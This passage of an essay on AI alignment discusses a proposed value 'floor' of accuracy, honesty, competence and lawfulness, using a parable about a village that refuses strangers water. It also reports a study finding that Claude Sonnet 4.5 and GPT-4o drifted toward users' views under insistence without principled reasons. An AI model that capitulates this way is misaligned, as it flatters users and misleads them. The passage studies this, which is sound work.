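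The same gap affects one of their own examples, hitting children at home, because they report that it remains lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. To be accurate, an assistant would have to tell parents about the harm hitting does, and this would change some minds. But a parent who believed all of it and still thought obedience justified the harm would not be making a factual mistake. The floor works better when a bad practice depends on false beliefs or on exceptions for the powerful. An assistant that respected the floor would have grounds to object if the villagers refused strangers because they wrongly thought that all of them carried disease, or if the law closed the wells to everyone and officials ignored it for their friends.

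Critics may say that the floor merely expresses the values of the modern West. Kazeev and Phan grant that they write from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than approval. Accuracy can be judged by the facts, competence by results, honesty by whether the system's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness by how predictably rules apply. This explains how one could test a system, but not why these four standards belong in the floor and others don't. Hospitality, for example, could be tested by counting how many travellers leave a village thirsty, and that number wouldn't depend on anyone's approval either.

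They have two further defences. One is that almost any goal requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. That is plausible, but the goals in question include keeping strangers away from the water. The other is that the floor expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, rather than what they reward in the moment. This relies on people's reflective attitudes over their actual ones, so it is also an idealisation, but it is much smaller than CEV and researchers could partly check it by asking people.

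### Giving way to reasons or to pressure

Whichever standard Amina's new village starts with, it matters whether people revise it because they heard a good reason or because someone kept pressing them until they gave in. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this distinction to conversations with AI. They call a model's change of position principled if it responds to new evidence, a new argument or a value the user had not considered, and capitulation if the user merely insisted. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions of value, both models tended to move towards the user's view, and these changes were seldom principled.

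An assistant with this habit would agree with Amina that the refusal was cruel, and with her neighbours that it was proper. Each side would become more confident without hearing the other's case. A better assistant would tell Amina why her neighbours keep their gates shut, and tell them what she saw when the man turned away. Its designers would still have to decide which reasons were worth passing on, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about whose idea of a principled change should count.
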